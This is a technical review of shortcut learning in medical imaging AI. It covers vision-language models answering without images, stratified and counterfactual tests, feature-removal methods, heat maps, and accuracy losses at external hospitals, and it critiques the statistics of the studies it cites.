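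This figure can also be too low. If the history and the scan both point to pneumonia, adding the scan doesn't change the answer, even for a model that reads it perfectly. Researchers can check for this by removing the question text instead and leaving the image and the answer options. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports such a test on Polish medical exam questions, in which models generally did better without the image than without the question. Some questions make little sense without their text, though, so the comparison somewhat understates what the images contribute.

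### Whether a model ignores an image that it has

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one, just as a radiologist who can guess a diagnosis from the referral letter still looks at the scan. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models use the image by keeping the question fixed and swapping the X-ray for another patient's. Some of the new X-rays had the same label for the finding, so the answer should have stayed the same. Others had the opposite label, so the answer should have changed.

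| Model | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

When the image was swapped for another, Gemma's and Qwen's answers changed far more often if the new image had a different label, so both models clearly used the image, and to a similar extent. Removing the image altogether would have suggested that Gemma depended on it entirely and Qwen mostly did not, because Qwen still gave 64.3% of its correct answers while Gemma declined every question about whether a finding was present. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the swap changed the label. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered "yes" to every question.

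Even Gemma kept 46% of its originally correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one that called for the opposite answer. Labelling errors may explain some of these cases, since many labels were mined from reports and an "opposite" label is sometimes wrong. They are unlikely to explain all of them, because two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

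### What happens inside the models

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages in the internal activity of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, while an image was present. They couldn't directly observe whether a model was ignoring the image, so they compared each response with the one the model gave without it. They labelled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it then said that it couldn't answer or was unsure.

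They reworded each question four times, which sometimes changed the label even though the image and the meaning stayed the same. This gave them closely matched pairs of responses. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal activations. On VQA-RAD, a linear probe was 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses was 62% accurate for Ovis and 59% for Qwen. So the internal activations contained some information about the label that the words did not.

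A probe given the difference between the model's activity with and without the image reached 97% and 96% accuracy. Much of this accuracy follows from how the label is defined, because the label depends on how similar the model's responses are with and without the image, and similar responses should come with similar activity.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the image. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They measured how much the question text helps Ovis with

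$$\text{PHI} = \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{empty prompt})$$

The average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, the text multiplied the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and by 0.7 on VQA-RAD. There were still many mirage-like responses on VQA-RAD, and another language model judged that 98% of them were to questions a person couldn't answer without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the text can't explain these responses, but that a false internal image might.

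Rewording questions would fix only the first cause, but the evidence for the second is thin. A model that answers "no" whenever it is unsure would also respond the same way with and without the image, and would need no internal picture to do so. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis, and haven't tested whether altering the internal activity changes the answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that they also didn't test the model with a wrong image, which would help to show whether it was responding to the image's content.

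### Newer models and harder benchmarks

Developers have since replaced the models in *Mirage* and the stress tests, so the exact percentages are out of date, but later results suggest that the problem has persisted at least into 2026. In *Hearsay* (2026), three frontier models, including GPT-5.4, gave diagnoses for images nobody had supplied, and the diagnoses shifted with the patient's demographic details. When asked about a missing picture of a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time in one condition, but it always refused when the researchers wrote "skin lesion" instead. In the condition where demographic details mattered most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with a note that there was no image, which software that reads only the diagnosis field would miss.

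Models are less likely to have been trained on new exam questions. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on Spain's specialist entrance exams of January 2026. The best overall accuracy was 94.8%. The odds of a correct answer on questions with an image were 0.33 times those on other questions when the models received the image, and 0.11 times when they didn't. If accuracy on the other questions were 95%, these ratios would correspond to about 86% with the image and 68% without. The images therefore seem to have helped the models a lot, although the text alone was often enough. There was no clear sign that the models relied on surface clues such as answer length.

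Some developers now try to make models detect missing or irrelevant images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses training, while *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a separate check before the answer is released. In its tests, withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest confidence removed more than half of the remaining mirages. These methods protect a patient whose scan failed to upload, but they don't stop a model from answering from the text when a suitable image is present.

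Some benchmark makers have tried to choose or write questions that can't be answered without the image. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,000 questions on which models scored 5.2% without the image. As with B-Clean, a score so far below chance suggests that the selection favoured questions where the text misleads, so it doesn't prove that no clues remain. For *SPARC-Rad* (2026), radiology trainees wrote questions about where things are and how many there are, with short written answers instead of options. This removes the clues in the options, but a model could still guess the usual position of a catheter.

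The other approach is to publish a text-only baseline alongside the scores. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark for three-dimensional brain scans, uses a very simple one that gives the most common answer for each type of question. It scores 49.4% on the questions with fixed answer options, where chance is 39.5%. *NeuroQA* compares models with this baseline mainly on questions whose answers are hard to judge by eye, and no current model beats it. Two human raters averaged 48.9% on a sample of the same kind of question, also no better than the baseline. The sample was small, so their true accuracy might be somewhat higher than the baseline, but their result makes it difficult to say what a model's low score on this benchmark means.

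## Testing which features the model uses

Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's can show that a model uses the image, but not which part it uses. A pneumothorax detector might respond to the collapsed lung, the chest drain or both. Researchers can test which by comparing patients with and without drains, by editing drains into or out of the images, or by changing how strongly the model encodes drains. They can also study heat maps and the model's internal features, which are weaker evidence of what the model uses but may reveal cues nobody had suspected.

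### Sorting the test images by cue

A stratified test scores a model separately on cases with and without a suspected cue. It needs only real images and some annotation:

1. Mark every test image for the cue, without looking at the model's output.
2. Sort the images into four groups, according to whether they show the disease and whether they show the cue.
3. Compute the AUROC for different pairs of groups, always one ill group against one healthy group.

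The choice of groups greatly affects the AUROC. The table gives the expected AUROC of three invented detectors. A pneumothorax raises the first detector's score by one standard deviation, and a drain has no effect on it. A pneumothorax and a drain each raise the second detector's score by one standard deviation. The third detector responds only to drains.

| Ill patients | Healthy patients | Ignores drains | Uses both | Uses only drains |
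|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | No drain | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| No drain | No drain | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| With drain | With drain | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| No drain | With drain | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Researchers can also build a test set in which the cue is unrelated to the disease, for example with drains in half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. The three detectors would then score 0.76, 0.74 and 0.50. This test singles out the third detector but barely distinguishes the first two. Reversing the link, as in the last row of the table, distinguishes all three.

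*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports a stratified test for drains. Two data science students with no medical training learned to recognise drains and labelled CheXpert images until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. They labelled independently, discussed any disagreements and discarded the images they couldn't settle. The team trained networks on up to 24,000 other CheXpert images and tested them on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, from CheXpert and from ChestX-ray14. The table gives the AUROCs after training on all 24,000.

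| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Like the network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, these models had learned to use features other than drains. But the gap between the top and bottom rows doubled on the second dataset, from 0.08 to 0.16. When the images came from a different source, performance fell by only 0.04 for patients with drains, but by 0.11 for those without. The smaller drop is consistent with the models using a cue that looks the same at every hospital, although large pneumothoraces may also be easier to recognise anywhere.

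None of the healthy images in these tests showed a drain, so the results cover only the first two rows of the earlier table. Hospitals also see patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain, and patients with a drain for fluid. A model that relies on drains would raise false alarms for these patients, and these tests don't measure how many.

### Matching

Since doctors tend to drain larger pneumothoraces, the gap of 0.08 may partly reflect size. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching each patient who has a drain with one who doesn't, but who has a pneumothorax of similar size, is of similar age and had an X-ray on the same scanner. The scanner can matter a great deal. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts, cites work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted hip-fracture labels.

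Matching on age alone can remove few images. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, balanced a chest X-ray dataset by age and kept 16,093 of 17,723 images, because patients with and without the disease differed by only three years on average. Each further requirement removes more patients. If a third of 300 undrained pneumothoraces are similar in size to a drained one, half of those come from the right scanner, and half of those are from patients of a suitable age, only 25 are left. The 95% margin of error for an AUROC of 0.77 is about ±0.04 with 300 ill and 300 healthy patients, but about ±0.13 with 25 of each, which is too wide to distinguish a gap of 0.08 from chance. Detecting such a gap four times out of five would take more than 200 patients in each group after matching.

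Matching also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If patients with drains lie on their backs for the X-ray and the others stand, and the dataset doesn't record their position, the effect of position will look like an effect of the drain.

### Editing the image

A counterfactual image avoids the search for matching patients, because the comparison is between two versions of one patient's image.

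1. Change only the cue, by pasting it in, erasing it or using a generative model.
2. Run the model on both versions and record how much the output changes.
3. Make a control edit of the same kind that leaves the cue alone, and record that change too.
4. Repeat this for many patients, adding the cue to some images and removing it from others.

The marker swap by DeGrave and colleagues was an experiment of this kind on two images, with 1,000 random patches as controls. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite another, in which Winkler and colleagues found that adding surgical skin markings to close-up photographs of moles could reverse a network's diagnosis.

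Pasting works for objects with a clear outline, such as a marker or a tube. To add something diffuse, such as fluid in the lungs, researchers need a generative model. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used one to test whether chest X-ray models treat one disease as a cue for another. The researchers took X-rays whose reports noted no abnormality and made six versions of each, adding a different finding every time. They ran four existing chest X-ray models on the originals and the edited versions.

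Adding one finding changed every model's scores for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia. Ark+, a foundation model for chest X-rays, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. A high score for pneumonia may therefore reflect general illness rather than any sign of pneumonia, although some increase could be sensible because a patient with one disease is more likely to have another.

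It is less certain how much of the change came from the added finding. Two radiologists, one still in training, looked at 800 edited images and judged 93% realistic. For the six findings that Cooke and colleagues kept, they saw the requested finding in 89–99% of cases. However, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images for most findings, and in 92% of those with added lung fluid, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was correct.

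An edit can also leave traces that no radiologist would notice, because a generative model usually redraws the whole picture, not just the part that is supposed to change. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared 943 artificial X-rays from RoentGen, the generator on which RoentMod is built, with 1,000 real ones. A network trained to detect differences in contrast could tell the artificial X-ray from the real one in about 95% of pairs. The artificial X-rays were generated from text descriptions alone, so the traces may be fainter when the generator starts from a real image. But two of the four models in Cooke and colleagues' experiment tended to predict fluid in the lungs whichever finding had been added, as one would expect if they were responding partly to traces left by the generator.

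A null edit can measure how much the image generator itself changes the model's score. Researchers pass the original image through the same generator without asking it to add a finding. If adding a lung mass raises the pneumonia score by 30 points and the null edit raises it by 20, only 10 points are due to the mass.

Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited images. Its scores for other findings changed much less when they edited a disease into an image, although it tended to miss one finding when another was present, because each edited training image had only one. Passing a test made with the same generator is weak evidence, since the network may just have learned to ignore that generator's traces. The results on real X-rays are more convincing. In external tests, AUROC for five of the six findings was 1–11% higher than with a network trained only on real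 images.

Even a perfect edit tests only the cue that someone thought to edit. The cue's effect may depend on the rest of the image. For example, a chest drain might change the model's output when the lung looks abnormal but not when it looks healthy, so the edits should cover both kinds of image.

### Changing how strongly the model encodes an attribute

Researchers can't add or remove the signs of age in an X-ray, because age affects the bones, heart and lungs all at once. Brown and colleagues alter the network instead of the image, in a procedure they call shortcut testing.

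1. Add a second output that predicts age and shares the network's internal features with the disease output.
2. Train many copies of the network, with a setting that makes the shared features encode age more strongly in some copies and more weakly in others.
3. Freeze each copy and train a new layer to predict age from its features. The smaller the average error, the more strongly the copy encodes age.
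4. Measure how much each copy's sensitivity and false-alarm rate vary with the patient's age.
5. Check whether the results of steps 3 and 4 are correlated across the copies.

If a model uses age as a shortcut to predict disease, copies of the model that encode age weakly should have more even error rates across age groups. If the model encodes age but doesn't use it for this prediction, changing how strongly it encodes age should make no consistent difference to how even the error rates are.

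Brown and colleagues trained 125 copies of a model to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) in ChestX-ray14. They repeated the experiment on an age-balanced version of the data and on a biased version in which they had widened the age gap between patients with and without effusion. A negative correlation in the table means that copies with less age information had more even error rates.

| Version of the data | Average age gap | AUROC | Correlation |
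|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The method therefore detected a shortcut where the researchers had strengthened one and found none where they had removed it. The results are also some of the best evidence that a model can encode a feature without using it. Among copies of the model that could predict age about equally well, to within 8.5–9.5 years, performance varied by about 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

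Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut if it makes error rates less equal without considerably improving performance, so their correlation doesn't show how much a cue adds to a score. The AUROCs allow a rough estimate. If ages have a standard deviation of about 17 years, an 11-year gap in mean age would give a program using only the patient's age an AUROC of about 0.68. Adding age to a detector that scores 0.88 should give about 0.90, assuming the two sources of information are independent. The network trained on the biased data scored 0.901. A shortcut can therefore make a model much less reliable for patients of an atypical age while adding only 0.02 to its overall score.

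The same test found a race-based shortcut in networks that detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert images. Copies that encoded race more strongly had error rates that differed more between racial groups (correlation 0.47), and some of the fairer copies were just as accurate as the original. As Glocker and colleagues argued, showing that a network encodes race doesn't establish that it uses this shortcut, but varying the encoding can.

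A skin-disease model missed acne more often in older patients, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. They may be right, but −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion. The p-value also depends on how many copies of the model they train, and with 200 copies the same correlation would have been significant.

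The method only works if the attribute is recorded for each patient. It also fails if the setting in step 2 doesn't change the encoding much, so researchers should check the range of age errors before interpreting the correlation.

### Removing the hospital from a model's features

Pathology researchers have tried to remove all information of one kind, usually about the hospital, from a foundation model's features. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small adapter on its features. A classifier learns to identify the hospital from the adapter's output, while the adapter learns to make that classifier fail. Zhang reports that the hospital became much harder to predict and that disease classification stayed as good or improved.

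Suppose an adapter lowers the AUROC for predicting the hospital from 0.95 to 0.58 and the AUROC for predicting the disease from 0.98 to 0.96. Most of the disease information evidently survives without the hospital information. But the share of wrongly ranked pairs has doubled, from 2% to 4%, and the classifier could have lost either a shortcut or some real signs of disease. Testing it with and without the adapter on images in which hospital and disease are unlinked would help to show which. The adapter should lower the disease AUROC on those images if it removed real signs of disease, but not if it removed only a shortcut.

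*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) warns that removing hospital information can also remove disease information when the two are correlated. It adds that researchers often claim to have removed the hospital's influence without measuring how much is left.

If a model performs worse after the features that identify the hospital are removed, that doesn't prove it had been using the hospital as a cue, because those features may also describe anatomy. The clearest example is in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), which examines foundation models for brain MRI. One task was to outline brain structures, scored by the Dice coefficient, which is 0 when two outlines don't overlap and 1 when they coincide. Removing the directions in feature space that identified the hospital, at all five stages of the network,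 cut the score from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83, so the loss came from those particular directions, which also described anatomy.

Removing hospital information can also go further than is useful. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports on microscope slides of the stomach from several hospitals. Before any correction, a simple classifier identified the hospital from the features with 91.0% accuracy. Subtracting each hospital's average from its slides reduced this to 70.9%. Always guessing the most common hospital would give 52%. A stronger correction reduced hospital identification to 57–59% but did not improve results on the diagnostic task, so some of the hospital information left by the first correction was apparently harmless.

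An unchanged score after removal is also ambiguous. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained networks on data in which sex almost perfectly predicted the disease, and the networks did badly on patients who broke the pattern. Removing the direction that encoded sex from the networks' features did not change their performance. One explanation is that other directions also carried information about sex, which the classifier could still use.

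The ideal test finds features that differ between scanners when the tissue is the same. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used paired images of 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each digitised in two different ways. Because both images in a pair show the same sample, a feature that separates them can't reflect a difference in disease. They zeroed the features that best identified how an image was digitised, then trained a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. This improved performance on images from other scanning and preparation methods, although the best number of features to remove depended on where the test images came from.

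Phuntsho and colleagues treat a drop in how well the scanner can be predicted from a model's features as an intermediate result, not as evidence that the model is safe to use in a clinic. They review a study in which Vardi and colleagues adapted UNI, a pathology foundation model, to reduce the differences between hospitals in its features. On a lung-cancer task, the average of sensitivity and specificity at hospitals that had supplied no training data rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. BIFOLD reports that corrections made after training substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors in the PathoROB tests but did not eliminate it.

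### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's output. If a pneumonia detector's heat map highlights a text marker in the corner, something is probably wrong. A heat map shows only where the relevant information was, not what it was, so one centred on the lungs is less reassuring than developers often assume. A chest drain runs through the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so a heat map highlighting that side may not show which of the two the model used. Similarly, the network that associated a large optic disc with glaucoma would probably produce a heat map centred on the disc, where an eye doctor would also look.

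A scanner's contrast and noise affect the whole image rather than one location, so their heat map may look like an unremarkable blur over the chest. Achara and colleagues add that people usually inspect heat maps one image at a time and look for visible cues. Neither habit helps them find a cue such as a patient's sex on a brain scan, which networks can detect but clinicians generally can't.

A method called SpRAy helps with the first problem by automatically grouping images with similar heat maps, so that a person can review a few clusters instead of thousands of pictures. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on synthetic and real datasets in which they had linked a known misleading cue very strongly to the label. SpRAy struggled when the cue was complex and when very few images broke the link.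 The second condition is typical of the benchmarks that most need checking, because a cue that almost always accompanies the disease raises the score the most.

Achara and colleagues' own method, OSCAR, replaces inspection with a statistical test. It uses three networks: the one under suspicion, one trained for the same task on data balanced by the suspected attribute, and one trained to predict the attribute. For each network, OSCAR divides the heat maps into regions and ranks them by typical importance. It then tests whether the rankings from the suspect and attribute networks agree more than the balanced network's ranking can explain.

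The main result is a partial correlation, which is near 0 if there is no such extra agreement and 1 if the agreement is complete. Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect effusion on CheXpert images in which all but 25 of the 5,000 patients with effusion were women and all but 25 of the 5,000 without it were men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image. For Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain MRI, it was 0.89. The CheXpert correlation fell towards zero as they added more men with effusion and women without it.

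Probing for sex did not show this distinction. In one type of network, the probe predicted patients' sex from the internal features with an AUROC of 0.924 after the most biased training and 0.909 after balanced training. The two networks encoded sex almost equally well, but the biased one did much worse on patients who did not fit the pattern in its training data.

OSCAR shows only that two networks give weight to similar image regions. Breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs, near where fluid collects, so a sex detector and an effusion detector could rank the same regions highly for different reasons. Comparison with the balanced network should remove some of this overlap. The method also needs roughly aligned images and a recorded attribute, so it can test for a suspected shortcut such as sex but can't reveal one based on an unrecorded scanner setting.

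### Searching for unknown cues

Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, look for shortcuts by measuring how early in a network the answer appears. A network processes an image in layers, and the early ones mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges. Prediction depth is the layer from which a simple classifier, given the network's features at that point, gives the same answer as the full network. A text label on an image is visually simple, so a network that relies on it might reach its answer at an earlier layer than one that recognises faint disease.

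Boland and colleagues combined prediction depth with a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and identified the layers where several known shortcuts appeared. They also found that a shortcut's visual complexity was related to how deep in the network it appeared and how much the network relied on it. A prediction settled in the early layers is only a reason to look more closely, because some disease is also easy to see, such as a large effusion that whitens half the chest and probably needs few layers to detect.

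Another approach is to check the dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", which are networks that recognise only a difference in contrast or sharpness. The researchers divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two halves and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, a network that learned to separate the halves couldn't be using disease to do it.

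Each detector then had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without the infection came from the same hospitals in the same months. In the first, its AUROC for COVID-19 had to be close to 0.5, because a detector that responded to signs of the disease could raise a false alarm. In the second, the researchers deliberately altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's X-rays, and the AUROC had to be close to 1.

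On COVIDx, the certified detectives predicted the COVID-19 label with AUROCs of 0.84 from sharpness and 0.81 from contrast. A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on held-out images from the same collection but 0.57–0.61 on three other datasets. A network trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on held-out images from its own collection and 0.75–0.79 on other datasets. The detectives' results show that the cues were available in COVIDx, but not that the diagnostic network used them, and sharpness alone, with an AUROC of 0.84, can't account for a perfect score. The method also requires someone to choose which type of cue to test for, though they don't need to know whether it is present.

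In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to name the cues. They trained a simple classifier to detect pneumothorax from the features of RAD-DINO, a foundation model for X-rays. The training set was an extreme case, with 576 patients who had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 who had neither.

They trained a sparse autoencoder to break RAD-DINO's features into recognisable parts. This network re-expresses a model's internal features as a much longer list, here of 12,288 features, of which only a few are active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated the two groups of patients. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature picked out in the images and scored it from 0 to 10, without access to any drain labels. They used one prompt to ask whether the feature marked a tube,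 drain or line, and another to ask only whether it marked something that wasn't itself evidence of pneumothorax.

The first prompt yielded 24 features with a score of at least 8, and the second yielded 38. Both sets included chest drains, and the set from the more general prompt also included heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip at its edge. As a check, Fel and colleagues used drain annotations to calculate the direction in RAD-DINO's features that best represented a drain. The directions they had derived from the language model's scores covered almost all of that direction (0.98, where 1 is complete).

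They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions, and tested it on four groups of patients, divided by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. Accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst was 33.3% without the penalty and 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Several versions with the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%. Because penalising reliance on those features improved accuracy in the worst group, the original classifier had probably been using them.

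The test set had 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. Reporting the lowest accuracy among four small groups also biases the result downwards. A classifier that was truly 60% accurate in every group would score about 50% in its worst group on average. The comparison with balanced training is therefore imprecise, and 56% would be a poor result for a pneumothorax detector in any case.

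The search also depends on whether the language model can describe what a feature responds to. Drains, leads and printed text are easy to describe, but a feature that responded to one scanner's noise pattern would activate on images with nothing visible in common, so it might get a low score or a plausible but wrong description.

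## Testing at other hospitals

External validation can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified. For example, if a model links one scanner's noise pattern with pneumonia, its score should fall at a hospital without that scanner. But a new hospital also has different patients and equipment, and often different labels, so a fall doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. A steady score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because some cues accompany the disease at every hospital.

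### Seven networks on four datasets

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven standard networks on each of four public chest X-ray datasets and tested every network on all four. PadChest comes from a Spanish hospital, and the other three datasets are American. The researchers matched the labels for five diseases and "no finding", kept only X-rays taken from back to front, and split the data by patient. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six labels and the seven networks.

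| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

DenseNet161, the best network within CheXpert, scored 0.848 there and 0.561 on MIMIC-CXR. More than half of the 84 external scores were below 0.6.

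Some networks transferred surprisingly well, mostly to PadChest. ResNet101 trained on CheXpert scored 0.880 on PadChest and 0.816 on CheXpert itself, and two other networks also did better on PadChest than on their own test sets. PadChest may be easier, since networks trained on it had the highest internal scores. The PadChest average is also less precise than it looks. Pneumothorax counts for a sixth of it, but only 48 pneumothorax images were left after filtering, so the test set probably had about five.

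ResNeXt101, a close relative of ResNet101, was trained the same way on CheXpert and scored slightly higher internally (0.831), but only 0.543 on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the network. That fits the averages, but they trained each network only once on each dataset, so a gap like the one between these two networks could come from their design or from luck in training.

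The poor transfer between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is also odd, because the same program labelled both. Networks trained on MIMIC-CXR did little better than chance on CheXpert, although networks trained on CheXpert predicted CheXpert labels fairly well. Performance fell much less in the three-hospital study by Zech and colleagues. Differences in how the datasets' creators processed the images might explain part of the poor transfer, but Rafferty and Rajan didn't test that separately.

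The researchers trained a DenseNet161 to identify which dataset an image came from. It was correct for 89.7% of CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of the images from each of the other three datasets, compared with 25% for guessing. A network can therefore easily distinguish the datasets. This can't by itself explain the high internal scores, because all the images in an internal test come from the same source, so recognising that source doesn't help to separate sick patients from healthy ones. Recognising the source does help when datasets with different disease rates are pooled.

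Two radiologists reviewed 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, 20 per label in each dataset. Each radiologist agreed with about half of the CheXpert labels, and they agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. For pneumonia on CheXpert, they agreed with only 35% and 15%. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist's answer on 64 of them. Most of these errors therefore seem to have arisen when the program extracted labels from the reports.

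The averages aren't error rates for the whole datasets, because the sample had equal numbers of each label. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. The study renamed the "lung lesion" label "lung cancer". This label had some of the lowest agreement, and the radiologists may have rejected some labels because of the new name.

### How far scores usually fall

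Most published falls in performance are smaller than these. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. Performance fell for 81% of the algorithms. It fell by at least 0.05 for 49% and by at least 0.10 for 24%. None of the study characteristics they examined was associated with the size of the fall. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

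*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), the most recent peer-reviewed review to cover radiology in general, reports a median fall in AUROC of only about 0.03, but just six studies of CT and MRI met its criteria. Specificity fell most, from 94% to 70%, for a program that detects neck fractures, which was tested on older trauma patients. Suleman and colleagues rated that study at high risk of bias because it compared 50 selected patients with fractures and 50 without. A specificity of 70% measured on 50 patients is compatible with a true value from about 56% to 81%.

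A newer preprint, *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), reports a median fall of 0.09 across 100 studies. However, its search found exactly 100 records and excluded none, which is so unusual that the figure is hard to trust.

Recent reviews of single tasks mostly report modest falls in performance at other hospitals. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found that accuracy fell by a median of 0.064 in the 27 of 78 studies that tested at another centre. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, which covers models that predict a mutation in brain tumours, gives pooled AUROCs of 0.91 internally and 0.88 externally, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

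Some commercial products also stay accurate at other hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a 2026 study of RBfracture, which detects broken limbs on X-rays. Its sensitivity was 80–86% and its specificity 93–96% at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, with 500 consecutive patients at each. But its sensitivity for wrists and hands was 75% at one hospital and 91–94% at the others, so overall results can be similar across hospitals even when results for one body part differ.

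These figures may understate the usual drop in accuracy at other hospitals, because most developers never test there. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 18.8% of studies, and suggests that groups with stronger methods may be more likely to attempt it.

A rise in the external score also needs explaining. Yu and colleagues warn that it may come from data leakage or an unrepresentative dataset. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their comment that one breast ultrasound dataset "contained very straightforward examples".

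### Finding the cause of a fall

Castro and colleagues classify the ways two medical datasets can differ, including in their patients, disease rates, labelling and equipment. Each difference can lower a model's score even if the model uses no shortcut, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Different prevalence | Recalculate PPV at the original prevalence |
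| Badly placed threshold | Compare AUROCs, then reset the threshold on some local cases and score the rest |
| Different mix of patients | Compare patients of similar age, severity and other illnesses |
| Different label definitions | Have one panel relabel a sample from both hospitals under one rule |
| Different equipment | Change the scanner settings but not the patients |
| Shortcut feature | Compare cases with and without the cue at both hospitals, or edit the cue |

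A difference in prevalence is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose two hospitals differ only in the share of patients who have pneumonia, and at both, a model flags 85% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 340 | 34 |
| False alarms | 30 | 48 |
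| PPV | 92% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For a yes-or-no output, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.90 at both hospitals. PPV falls by more than half, although the model is no worse at recognising pneumonia.

Average precision, a common score in competitions, also depends on prevalence. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compares chest X-ray models on images from PadChest and from an external source, the US National Institutes of Health. It cautions against concluding from the result that external tests are easier, since the two sets differ in both labels and images.

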